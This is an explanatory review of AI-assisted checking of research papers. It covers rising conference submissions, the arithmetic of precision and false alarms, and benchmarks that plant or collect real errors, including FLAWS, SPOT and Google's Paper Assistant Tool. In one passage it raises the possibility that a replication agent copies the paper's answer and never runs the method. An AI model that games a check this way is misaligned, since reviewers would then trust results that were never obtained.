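# AI review, error detection and replication of research papers

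## What checking a paper involves and why it is scarce

AI checking of research papers means using language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to criticise manuscripts, look for mistakes in proofs, data and code, and replicate published results. The need is easiest to see in machine learning, where submissions to three flagship conferences more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. How much a model could help depends on what people now do when they check a paper, which is less than outsiders tend to assume.

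### How people check papers now

The first check on a paper is peer review. Authors send a manuscript to a journal or conference, an editor passes it to a few researchers who work on similar questions, and these reviewers write critiques and recommend acceptance or rejection. In machine learning, conferences review and publish much of the research that would go to journals in other fields. One of the largest is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose 2027 author guidelines allow nine pages of main text, without the authors' names. Reviews come out about six weeks after the submission deadline. Authors then have two weeks to respond and revise in public, and the reviewers spend another three weeks conferring with an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers and recommends a decision.

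Reviewers don't have to read everything that authors submit. The same ICLR guidelines set no limit on appendices and don't require reviewers to read them. They encourage authors to upload code and reviewers to look at it, but require neither. They also suggest putting complete proofs in the appendix, so a reviewer can often do everything ICLR requires without following a proof to its end or running any code.

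In their post on ICLR's 2027 submission policies, the programme chairs, who run the conference, separate correctness (does convincing evidence support the main claims?) from significance (is the finding new, unexpected and important?). They call correctness mostly objective but say that verifying it can take a huge amount of work. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that line-by-line verification of dense proofs can take a reviewer days, and they say that reviewers rarely check proofs in full at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. Their tool is meant to solve this problem, so they have an interest in presenting it as serious, but the ICLR guidelines support their account. People outside the field treat acceptance as a sign of quality. The ICLR chairs count providing that sign among the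 purposes of review, because non-experts who cannot judge a paper's technical merit still have to base policy and business decisions on it.

After publication, no one is assigned to check a paper, so checking depends on readers who choose to do it. A reader who finds a mistake can write to the authors, post a public comment or send a letter to the journal, and the authors or editors may then publish a correction or retract the paper. A paper that no one tries to build on may never get a second close reading.

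The most demanding checks involve obtaining the result again. Reproduction means getting a paper's results with the authors' own code and data. Replication means getting them with newly written code or newly collected data. (Some fields swap the two terms.) A reproduction can succeed even when the paper is wrong, because if a bug in the code created the finding, the same code will create it again. Replication can expose such a bug, but it requires redoing much of the research. Neither is a routine part of conference review. ICLR strongly encourages but does not require a paragraph on where to find the code, proofs and data descriptions, and its review timetable includes no time set aside for anyone to use it.

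### More papers, and who reads them

The table gives the number of submissions to ICLR, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Jayaram and colleagues compiled the counts up to 2025. The 2026 figures come from ICLR's retrospective on its review process (ICLR, 2026), ICML's fact sheet (ICML, 2026) and, for NeurIPS, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for redesigning review.

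| Conference | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 2,594 | 3,014 | 3,422 | 4,955 | 7,304 | 11,672 | 19,525 |
| ICML | 4,990 | 5,513 | 5,630 | 6,538 | 9,653 | 12,107 | 24,661 |
| NeurIPS | 9,467 | 9,122 | 10,411 | 12,345 | 15,671 | 21,575 | 30,709 |
| Total | 17,051 | 17,649 | 19,463 | 23,838 | 32,628 | 45,354 | 74,895 |

The total rose by 39% in 2025 and by 65% in 2026. ICML submissions roughly doubled in a single year. The latest ICML count includes 743 position papers, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), but submissions would have roughly doubled even without them. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice the previous year's number, according to Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026).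 Computer vision grew more slowly. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports 16,092 submissions to the field's main conference, up 24%.

Figures for the number of submissions to ICLR 2027 vary. *Change the Funnel* expects more than 60,000, while a screenshot Hiemstra (2026) shared on social media shows 55,972. The lowest figure comes from *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of how far reviews repeat one another, which covers 40,559 reviewed papers from that edition, about double the 19,461 from the previous one. Abstracts that never became papers, and papers that the chairs rejected before review, may explain part of the gap.

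AI probably explains only part of the growth in submissions. The ICLR chairs point out that much of the growth came before AI tools could do a substantive part of the research, though they add that anyone can now generate "paper-shaped objects" without understanding the claims in them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cautions that the submission counts do not show that automation caused the growth, or that any particular reviewer's load increased.

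Reviewer numbers have grown as well. ICLR 2026 drew 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people, a little over four each. Rosters collected in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) show that ICLR's reviewer list doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 8,950 to 18,325, while submissions rose by 60%. The reviewer list at NeurIPS also grew faster than submissions. The number of area chairs did not keep up, and submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1 at ICLR and from 11.2 to 13.0 at NeurIPS. In 2026, ICLR's reviewer list also grew more slowly than submissions. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites the conference's fact sheet, which lists 21,674 reviewers, 18% more than the year before, for about two-thirds more papers.

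The number of reviewers is a poor measure of their expertise. Verma notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing, nearly always unpaid. The ICLR chairs write that people very early in their careers may lack the expertise to spot common mistakes in experimental design, and that a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have enough people able to do all the work. About a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. For 2027, ICLR therefore limits each author to 20 papers, only one of which can lack an author with the publication record needed to review. Anyone with three or more papers must review at least six.

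NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who happens to review. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports that both times, roughly half of the accepted papers would have changed in an independent rerun, although submissions had grown more than fivefold between the tests. Review was already that noisy when the conference was small, so volume doesn't explain everything that goes wrong. It may still contribute, and Zou, in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, plausibly links inconsistent reviews to the rising demand on reviewers.

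### Three jobs for a language model

People have proposed giving language models at least three different parts of this work, and each leaves a different task for a human.

The first way to check a paper is to criticise it. An AI review is a critique of a manuscript written by a language model, with or without tools such as code execution and literature search. Like a referee's report, it lists weaknesses, questions and suggested experiments. How much harm a mistaken review does depends on who receives it. For one week in September 2026, ICLR (2026) offered authors free critiques from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which reviewers and area chairs could not see. An author can ignore a bad suggestion and lose only a few minutes. Since July 2026, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has added one AI review, restricted to soundness, to the human reviews of every submission.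 AAAI ran a pilot at its 2026 conference that also put an AI review beside the human ones. In both cases, a mistaken criticism can reach the people who decide whether to accept the paper.

Error detection is the search for specific mistakes, as opposed to a judgement of novelty or importance. It produces a list of alleged errors, such as an inequality that points the wrong way or a table that does not add up, and somebody has to check whether each allegation is true. This takes work even for one of the easiest questions, whether a cited publication exists. In 2026, ICLR's chairs looked for references to publications that do not exist. Their software extracted the references from each submission and compared them with bibliographic databases and a web search, but it also flagged many genuine references, such as papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs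 reviewed the flagged cases first, and the programme chairs then checked all of them again by hand, so at least three people looked at every flagged paper before any rejection.

The third job is to reproduce or replicate the paper's results. This is work for an agent, a language model that works in steps with tools, for instance by writing and running code. The agent receives the paper, perhaps with the authors' code and data, and returns code, logs and numbers to compare with the published ones. If the numbers differ, the cause may be an error in the paper, a detail the authors left out, or an error in the agent's own code. If they agree, someone should still confirm that the agent ran the method and did not copy the answer from the paper. In both cases, a person who understands the experiment has to read what the agent did.

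### Why a good checker can still be mostly wrong

A checker's recall is the share of real errors it finds, and its precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. The other reported errors are false alarms. Measuring these requires a ground truth to score the checker against, such as a list of confirmed errors.

Recall on its own says little about how useful a checker is, because precision also depends on how common errors are. Let p be the share of papers that contain an error, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate: the share of sound papers in which the checker reports an error anyway. Out of all papers, a share pr has an error that the checker catches, and a share (1 − p)f has no error but draws a report. So

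precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 papers, 6% have a major error. A checker with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would catch 54 of the 60 flawed papers and raise false alarms on 94 of the 940 sound ones. Only 54 of its 148 reports would be correct, a precision of about 36%.

Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Hypothetical case, 1,000 papers | True reports | False reports | Precision |
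|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 54 | 94 | 36% |
| Recall of 100% | 60 | 94 | 39% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 54 | 9 | 85% |
| 1% of papers flawed | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 50% of papers flawed | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Perfect recall barely raises precision, but cutting false alarms raises it a great deal because sound papers far outnumber flawed ones. The last row shows how a test can overstate precision. A developer who tries this checker on a collection where half the papers are flawed will measure 90%, but a conference that runs it on ordinary submissions will get 36%.

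The checker is also useful when it reports nothing. Of the 852 papers without a report, only 6 are flawed, so the chance of a major error in such a paper falls from 6% to 0.7%. That could be enough for an organiser who only wants to know where to look first, but not for one who wants to reject papers.

An expert still has to sort the 54 from the 94, and this accounts for most of the expense. Suppose a model run costs k per paper and an expert's time costs h per report. Each confirmed error then costs k/(pr) + h/precision. With invented but plausible prices of $5 per run and $200 per report, this comes to about $93 of computing and $548 of expert time. Free computing would save only the $93. The expert cost falls only if precision rises or if each report becomes quicker to settle, for example because it comes with a counterexample that an expert can verify in minutes.

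The formula understates the checker's work by assuming one report per paper, when real tools list many. Inference scaling, or using more computation per paper through repeated or longer runs, raises recall but can lengthen the list. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, a model reports ten issues per run and has a 10% chance per run of finding a critical one, so ten runs leave a person with about 100 issues to sift for one real error. Their tool merges duplicate reports and screens out some false ones before anyone reads them.

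### The checking bottleneck in alignment research

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, may face a checking bottleneck, where results arrive faster than qualified people can verify them. This is more likely if AI agents come to do much of the research. Easier checking would help with crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, but it is less clear that it would help with fuzzy tasks, where competent experts may disagree. For example, rerunning an experiment on a model's behaviour can confirm the numbers, but not that the model will behave the same way in situations nobody has tried. Two experts may not even agree on whether a reported error on that kind of question is a false alarm.

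## Tests with errors planted in papers

A researcher can create a ground truth by planting an error in a published paper. The researcher gives the altered paper to a reviewer who doesn't know what changed, then checks whether the reviewer identified the error and its location. Repeating this with many papers measures the reviewer's recall.

Language models have scored anywhere from 12% to 99% on tests with errors planted in papers, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was designed. A test may ask the model for a general review or for a list of errors, which are different tasks. The scorer may accept a vague complaint about the right section or require the exact passage. How hard the errors are to find also depends on who writes them.

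### Human reviewers in 2008, models in 2026

Researchers were testing human reviewers with planted errors long before language models could read a paper. In one early test, reviewers received a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors, and 68% of them did not realise that its results did not support its conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*.

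In a larger study, published in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* in 2008, researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. They sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* puts the number of reviewers at 607. Between 418 and 522 of them examined each paper, and they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review.

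Training reviewers may not help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, although the results varied too much to rule out an effect. In the one trial that recorded time, at the *BMJ*, reviewers took a little under two hours per manuscript with or without training.

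In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint on medRxiv, a site for medical papers not yet peer reviewed. The team had given the 2008 manuscripts to 15 language models, none of them specially trained to assess medical papers. GeekWeek, a Polish technology site, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the planted errors, while the human reviewers found 27%. The weakest model found more than half. The models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

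(The 27% is slightly below the 29 to 33% implied by the averages for major errors. Counting the minor errors as well might explain the difference.)

A model could have done well by remembering the original papers, which had been in print for years, and noticing what had changed. Rust's team therefore ran a second test on 58 trials published in 2026, most of which came out after the models' training had ended. These trials contained the same 14 types of error as the first set, according to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a report on the Russian science site N + 1. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up the originals. Opus 5.5 reached 99%, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its high score.

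According to Гоменюк, two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored every review against a fixed answer key without knowing which model had written the review. Anthropic makes both judges and the top-scoring model. A fixed key gives a judge little room to favour a related model, but judges from another developer would have made the grading more convincing.

The comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison among models. Nobody asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error. A reviewer who finds that the investigators did not assign patients properly has enough reason to recommend rejection and may stop there. GeekWeek reports that Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* the comparison was somewhat unfair because a language model won't stop looking. The preprint also acknowledges this problem. The models could also draw on current clinical-trial standards,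 some of which were not in common use in 2008.

Early stopping probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If most reviewers had stopped at the first fatal flaw, they would have averaged close to one major error each, but they averaged nearly three. Still, the 27% measures what people wrote down in an ordinary review, which is less than they could have found if asked to search for errors. An editor may care mainly about what reviewers write down. To measure what they could find, someone would have to give human reviewers the 58 recent trials with the same instructions the models got.

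False alarms are a bigger problem for users of these models. The models reported flaws in 14 to 29% of cases on manuscripts without planted errors, according to GeekWeek. If each case is one manuscript and 6% of papers have a major error, a checker with 96% recall and a false-alarm rate in this range would be right in only 17 to 30% of its reports.

Some of those alarms may be correct, because unaltered papers can also have flaws. The models criticised unaltered articles from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, most often for conclusions that the results did not sufficiently support. In the fictitious manuscript, 68% of reviewers missed this kind of flaw. However, Гоменюк cautions that an error in an article does not show that the underlying study is fundamentally flawed, and would treat the models more like a spelling checker than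 a replacement for reviewers.

Rust drew a stronger conclusion, writing on social media that he would not review another paper without AI and that leaving the assessment of medical research to humans alone was becoming dangerous and unethical. The recall figures support using a model as a second reader, but they come from clinical trials, which are a favourable field because they follow strict methodological templates and a model can check a manuscript for departures from them.

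### FLAWS: errors that break a paper's main claims

Machine-learning papers follow no such template, and an error in one may be a single wrong step in an unfamiliar argument. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), including Shah, built a test of 713 such papers, each with one planted error. They started from 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025 that first appeared online after January 2025, to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training.

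Language models did almost all the work of planting the errors. A model first read a paper's source text and listed its main falsifiable claims. For each claim, it rewrote one or more passages to introduce an error that undermined the claim. Xi and colleagues instructed the model to make each error a conceptual flaw that fitted its surroundings and that a reader could detect from the text alone. They ran the procedure twice, once with Gemini 2.5 Pro and once with GPT 5.

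A fresh copy of the same model then discarded changes that openly pointed out a mistake or merely restated a limitation of the original paper, followed by errors it judged too easy. Software inserted the remaining changes into the papers, dropping any whose original wording it could not match closely enough. Finally, Xi and colleagues gave the model each altered paper, told it that somebody had broken one of the paper's claims, and asked it to find the error. They threw out every error it found.

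| Errors remaining | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After the validity check | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After removing errors judged too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After insertion into the text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| After removing errors the model found | 1,560 | 632 |
| After producing a readable PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| After choosing one per paper | 448 | 265 |

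In the test itself, a model receives the PDF and returns up to ten passages that it believes contain errors, with the most serious first. It cannot win by quoting the whole paper, because no passage may be longer than the longest one in the answer key for that error. The scoring software compares each passage with the key by counting word edits:

similarity = 1 − (word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed) / (words in the longer passage)

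A returned passage counts as a hit if its similarity to the correct one is above 0.5, or if an LLM judge, a language model that compares the passages with the answer key, gives a positive verdict. Two 20-word passages have a similarity of 0.6 if eight word substitutions turn one into the other. The software also compares runs of whole sentences within each passage, so a model can still score a hit if it quotes a little too much or too little.

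| Model | Error among its top 3 passages | Error among its top 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The last filter lowers these scores by design. At that stage, GPT 5 found 53% of its own errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 47% of its own, and the benchmark kept only the ones they missed. GPT 5's 39.1% is therefore its recall on unusually hard errors, many of which it had already missed once. An earlier filter had removed about four-fifths of the errors that GPT 5 wrote, because GPT 5 rated them too easy.

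The filter also affects the models unequally. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 63% of the errors in the final set and had overlooked them all, which may partly explain why it came last. Gemini still comes last when Xi and colleagues rank the models by a statistical score meant to offset such confounding factors.

Graduate-level researchers checked a sample of the errors by hand and judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT 5's to be genuine scientific errors. Where two annotators agreed on whether a model had found the error, the automatic scoring software correctly identified 98% of the hits, and 91% of the hits it reported were real.

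FLAWS does not measure precision, because nobody graded the passages that missed the planted error. Going by the two columns of scores, about half of GPT 5's hits ranked fourth or lower on its list, so a person would have had to read at least three other passages first. All five models date from 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems would find.

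### Errors sorted by type

An average over hundreds of errors can hide that a checker is good at finding one kind and useless at finding another. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, separated errors by type. He planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and kept the evidence against each one in the manuscript, so a careful reader could detect every error without outside knowledge. For example, if he changed a speed-up from 2.25 to 2.5 times in the introduction, the results section still gave 2.25.

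The two reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, models that can read both images and text. Both are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each wrote three reviews per paper under every condition, for a total of 9,900 reviews, including those of 165 unaltered manuscripts that Alharbi added. A review counted as a hit only if it correctly identified both where the error was and what it was.

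With an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. The rates for three of the error types show how uneven this was:

| Type of planted error | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 36% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

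A reader can often spot the first type within a single sentence. One altered paper claimed that a method "significantly outperforms" another and gave a p-value of 0.08, although significance usually requires a p-value below 0.05. The other two types require the reader to remember a statement and compare it with a table or paragraph elsewhere. For example, a paper might say that accuracy falls as a network gets deeper while its tables show the opposite. Neither model caught any error of this kind.

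The most effective change Alharbi tried was telling the models to check numbers against tables and descriptions against figures, which raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. This gives some support to Shah's objection about the 2008 reviewers, who also received an ordinary request for a review. Xi and colleagues mention that Liu and Shah found a similar result in 2023. GPT-4 struggled to identify flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them but did better when asked for errors.

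The models' odds of detecting an error were about 1.5 times as high when they received only the text as when they also received the figures. Adding figures raised the scores the models gave to papers, by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of ten for Qwen and 0.1 to 0.2 for Pixtral. With the checking instructions, Pixtral found 25% of the errors with or without the figures, while Qwen still found more without them (22% against 16%).

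Neither model reliably checked visual errors against the figures, although only nine errors could be detected from an image alone. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the models had never received. Someone relying on such a review could easily mistake an invented description for evidence that the model had inspected the data.

Alharbi also varied the author information. He left out the authors, assigned them to highly ranked institutions, or gave them invented affiliations that sounded like small colleges. These changes made no significant difference to error detection and moved the average scores by less than 0.1 points. The invented colleges had no reputation, so the result does not rule out prejudice against real institutions with poor reputations.

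The models' scores were not very informative. Human reviewers had given an average of 3.4 to clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones, while both models gave every group between 7.0 and 8.1. When Qwen acted as editor and decided which papers to accept, it agreed with the conference 60.6% of the time. A rule that accepted any paper with an average model score of at least 6 agreed with the conference equally often, even though it would accept nearly every paper because the scores were so high.

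Pixtral proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged whether reviews had found the errors, so its lead over Qwen calls for some caution. An author re-evaluated 63 of its judgements and agreed with 92% of them. The low overall rates are also weak evidence of how newer models would perform. In Rust's tests, models with openly available weights, as Qwen and Pixtral have, found 66 to 89% of the errors, though in a different field and with different kinds of error.

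### Comparing reviews of the same paper, intact and broken

Counting the planted errors a reviewer catches can overstate its skill, because a reviewer who complains about the statistics in every paper will sometimes be right by accident. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) avoided this with a counterfactual test, which compares a reviewer's comments on the original paper with its comments on a version whose reasoning no longer holds. According to Xi and colleagues, Dycke and Gurevych inserted logical errors, asked language models for ordinary reviews, and used RoBERTa, a small language model that can classify text, to measure how much the share of each review about soundness increased.

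If a model reads a paper's argument closely, breaking the argument should change its review. Complaints that the model makes about every paper appear in its reviews of both the original and the altered version, so they cancel out when the reviews are compared. This comparison also doesn't require a list of the exact passages that a reviewer should have flagged.

A shift towards soundness is only indirect evidence that a review caught the planted error. A review might replace one vague worry about soundness with a precise description of the error, and the measure would barely change. It might also devote more space to soundness without mentioning the error. Xi and colleagues object that the test cannot show whether a model located the mistake, and that a human reviewer would need the location to verify it. The two methods would work well together. An evaluator could score a review for the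 exact error, then check how often the same complaint appears in a review of the unaltered paper.

### How far the recall figures carry over

Planting errors gives researchers control that they cannot get with real mistakes, because they know the error is there and can change one thing at a time, such as the figures or the instructions. This makes failures especially informative. A model that misses a reversed trend when the correct table is in the same paper is not a dependable checker, even if real papers contain a different mix of errors.

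Success is harder to interpret, because overall recall depends on the mix of errors the designer chose to plant. Given only the text, Pixtral would score 67% on a test of only invalid statistical claims, 34% on an equal mix of the three types in the table, and zero on a test of only reversed trends. Nobody knows which mix would match the mistakes authors make. The same uncertainty applies to the inserted weaknesses that AAAI used to test its 2026 reviewing system.

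Real mistakes may also be harder to detect from the text than planted ones. Someone who plants an error by altering a sentence usually leaves the rest of a sound paper unchanged, so the remaining text can contradict the error. When a bug in the code produces wrong numbers, the same numbers can appear in the abstract, tables and figures, and nothing in the manuscript contradicts them. Xi and colleagues required every planted error to be detectable from the text, which excludes mistakes that only the code or raw data would reveal.

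These tests also can't show how common serious errors are, which a conference would need to know to estimate a checker's precision. Xi and colleagues inserted an error that undermines a main claim into every paper in FLAWS. Collections such as SPOT avoid artificial errors by using mistakes that people had already found in real papers, but they leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

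## Tests with errors that people had already found

Some mistakes found in published papers are on public record, in a correction, a retraction notice, or a reader's comment that the authors accept. A researcher can give a language model the uncorrected paper and check whether the model finds the recorded mistake. These errors are real, but the researcher can't choose them, and the record may contain little more than a statement that a theorem is wrong.

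### SPOT: errors that the authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors that people had already found in 83 papers. Some of the errors come from WithdrarXiv, a collection of about 14,000 papers that authors withdrew from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers that may not have been peer reviewed. The rest come from PubPeer, a website where readers comment anonymously on published work.

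GPT-4o, a language model, kept the roughly 27,000 records that pointed to a particular section, figure, equation or table. It then removed errors that a reader could detect only with other papers, data or code. Son and colleagues also dropped papers from before 2024, which models were more likely to have seen in training. That left 273 candidates. They kept a candidate only if the paper's authors had admitted the mistake, by withdrawing the paper or accepting the comment in a reply. Human annotators confirmed that the error was still visible in the archived PDF, and a second group audited their work.

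SPOT includes only errors that a paper's own authors admitted, so its errors are about as certain as errors in research get. This requirement also excludes every mistake whose author disputed it or never answered.

A model receives the paper's text and images and returns a list of errors, each with a location and a description. A report counts as a match only if its location agrees with the answer key and another model, GPT-4.1, judges that the two descriptions refer to the same error. A model that names the right theorem but the wrong flaw in it gets no credit. Precision and recall count only these matches. A third score covers repeated runs:

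pass@K = errors in the key found in at least one of K runs / all errors in the key

Each model read every paper eight times, and Son and colleagues estimated pass@K by repeatedly drawing K of the eight runs. If a model found an error in two of its eight runs, a single run drawn at random has a 25% chance of including it. The chance that at least one of four runs includes it is 1 − C(6,4)/C(8,4), or 79%, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. So pass@4 can be high for a model that finds an error only occasionally, and it doesn't count the false alarms that accumulate over four runs.

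In May 2025 the best model was OpenAI's o3, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 10.1% and 3.1%. The averages hide large differences between types of error:

| Type of error | Number | o3, one run | o3, four runs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, four runs | GPT-4.1, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation or proof | 37 | 34% | 68% | 38% | 2% |
| Duplicated figure | 27 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 41% |
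| Inconsistent data | 18 | 13% | 26% | 37% | 19% |
| Statistical reporting | 4 | 46% | 88% | 58% | 0% |
| Wrong reagent | 3 | 22% | 63% | 0% | 17% |
| Experimental set-up | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(These values come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives slightly different ones, such as 63% for o3 on equations and proofs over four runs.)

o3 was the best at proofs and never found a duplicated figure, while GPT-4.1 was the other way round. The overall recall therefore depends on the mix of errors, as it does in tests with planted ones. Son and colleagues partly chose that mix, because duplicated figures overwhelmed the collection until they removed some.

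The length of the papers also made the errors harder to find. For 36 errors outside equations and proofs, Son and colleagues gave the models only the page with the mistake instead of the whole paper. Recall rose by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 8.5 for o3.

### What a precision of 6% means

SPOT counted 94% of o3's reports as false alarms because they weren't in its answer key. Some of them may have described true errors that nobody had recorded. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, cautions that precision measured this way is not the share of criticisms that are true.

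The rule also limits how high precision can go. o3's recall and precision imply about 315 reports per run, a little under four per paper. If those reports had included all 91 errors, its precision would still have been only 29%.

Son and colleagues defend the rule with case studies in which experts reviewed the models' reports on a few papers. The experts confirmed one true error that was not in the answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged that a chemistry paper gave a surface area in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres per gram, which put it off by a factor of 10,000.

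Most of the other reports were misunderstandings. In the same paper, o3 flagged a contradiction because the authors recommended an acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 M and then used 0.2 M, but the recommended range was for the final mixture and 0.2 M was the concentration before mixing. In a withdrawn paper on algebraic geometry, both models criticised only Section 3, the one part that the real gap did not affect. In another mathematics paper, the models reported missing symbols in an integral as the authors' mistake, but the software that converted the PDF into text had dropped them.

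These cases suggest that most of o3's unmatched reports were wrong, though the experts may have been too strict. For a paper on irradiated plastic films, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the text gives two different conductivities for the same untreated sample. The case study does not establish whether the models were right.

### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which authors at several conferences have used before submitting, spends much more computation on each paper. The simplest way to do that would be to run a model many times, but nothing would stop several runs from concentrating on the same section and neglecting the others. A hard proof can also require more reasoning than fits in one model call. Jayaram and colleagues designed PAT to avoid both problems. It works in four stages:

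1. A segmenter agent groups the pages by theme, such as theory or experiments. The segments can overlap and need not consist of consecutive pages, so a theorem in the main text can go together with its proof in the appendix.
2. The segmenter gives each segment a light, medium or high budget of computation, depending on how dense and complex it is. An easy paper therefore costs less than a hard one.
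3. Deep Review agents check the segments. Each agent can see the full paper but concentrates on its own part. Most of the extra computation goes into this stage, where the agents run Gemini Deep Think or another Google system that coordinates many model calls.
4. A synthesis agent combines the reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to catch invented papers and theorems.

Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on the 26 mathematics and computer science papers in SPOT that had an error in an equation or proof, with 29 such errors in total. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), while PAT, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). Because there were so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for PAT's recall is wide, from about 74% to 96%.

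In a paper on dual Banach spaces, a topic in functional analysis, the single call accepted a false claim. PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem, and an expert can check a counterexample quickly.

Jayaram and colleagues list SPOT's original 21.1% beside their own results but warn that the figures are not directly comparable. Their grader accepts any description that is logically equivalent to the known error, and one of them audited every grade. They describe SPOT's grader as requiring exact keyword matches. (Son and colleagues describe it as a model that compares meanings once the locations agree, which is less strict than that but still stricter than PAT's.)

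The 21.1% also covers every type of error, including the duplicated figures that o3 always missed. o3 found 34% of the errors in equations and proofs in one run, which is a fairer baseline for the single call's 55%. Progress between 2025 and 2026 still looks substantial, but smaller than it does in the PAT paper's table.

o3's results also make it harder to tell how much PAT's design contributes. o3 doubled its score on equations and proofs, from 34% to 68%, simply by trying four times. Jayaram and colleagues compared PAT with one call, so their test does not separate the benefit of dividing up the paper from the benefit of computing more. A comparison with repeated calls at the same total cost would do so.

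They report no precision or false-alarm rate on SPOT. They acknowledge that PAT sometimes wrongly claims a proof is incorrect. In surveys of authors who had tried it, only 56% at one conference and 65% at another rated its feedback as mostly or entirely factual. Jayaram and colleagues argue that if arXiv had run a single model call on every submission, it would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers before the papers appeared. Whether authors would have acted on the model's reports depends on how many false ones came with them.

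### Papers withdrawn from arXiv

SPOT is small because its standard of proof is high. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, accepted less certain cases to get a larger set. They also started from WithdrarXiv, where 6,018 papers had a withdrawal comment that mentioned a critical error. They used a language model to select the comments that clearly specified the error. They then removed duplicates, errors that a reader could not detect from the manuscript, and comments that seemed to repeat a template. This left 1,225 papers, and they tested models on a random 245 of them.

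Each model could report up to five problems per paper. Two other model runs, by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, served as judges, and a paper counted as a hit only if both agreed that a report described the problem in the authors' comment. To estimate precision, the same judges read the paper and decided whether each report was true, so a true report outside the authors' comment could count. The models date from May and June 2025, and so do the prices:

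| Model | Papers with the known error found | Estimated precision | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.2% | 29.5% | $0.064 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 35.2% | $0.157 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 23.3% | $0.033 |
| o4-mini | 38.0% | 26.7% | $0.038 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% | 36.4% | $0.159 |

These results are for PDFs. When given the papers' source text instead, o3 reached 50.6% at $0.077 per paper, and the most expensive model cost $0.217. Claude scored low because it reported no problem in 65% of the PDFs.

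Running o3 cost about 13 cents for every known error it found. The model also produced about ten reports for every known error, and somebody would have to read them. At the invented price of $200 per report used earlier, reading them would cost about $2,000 per known error.

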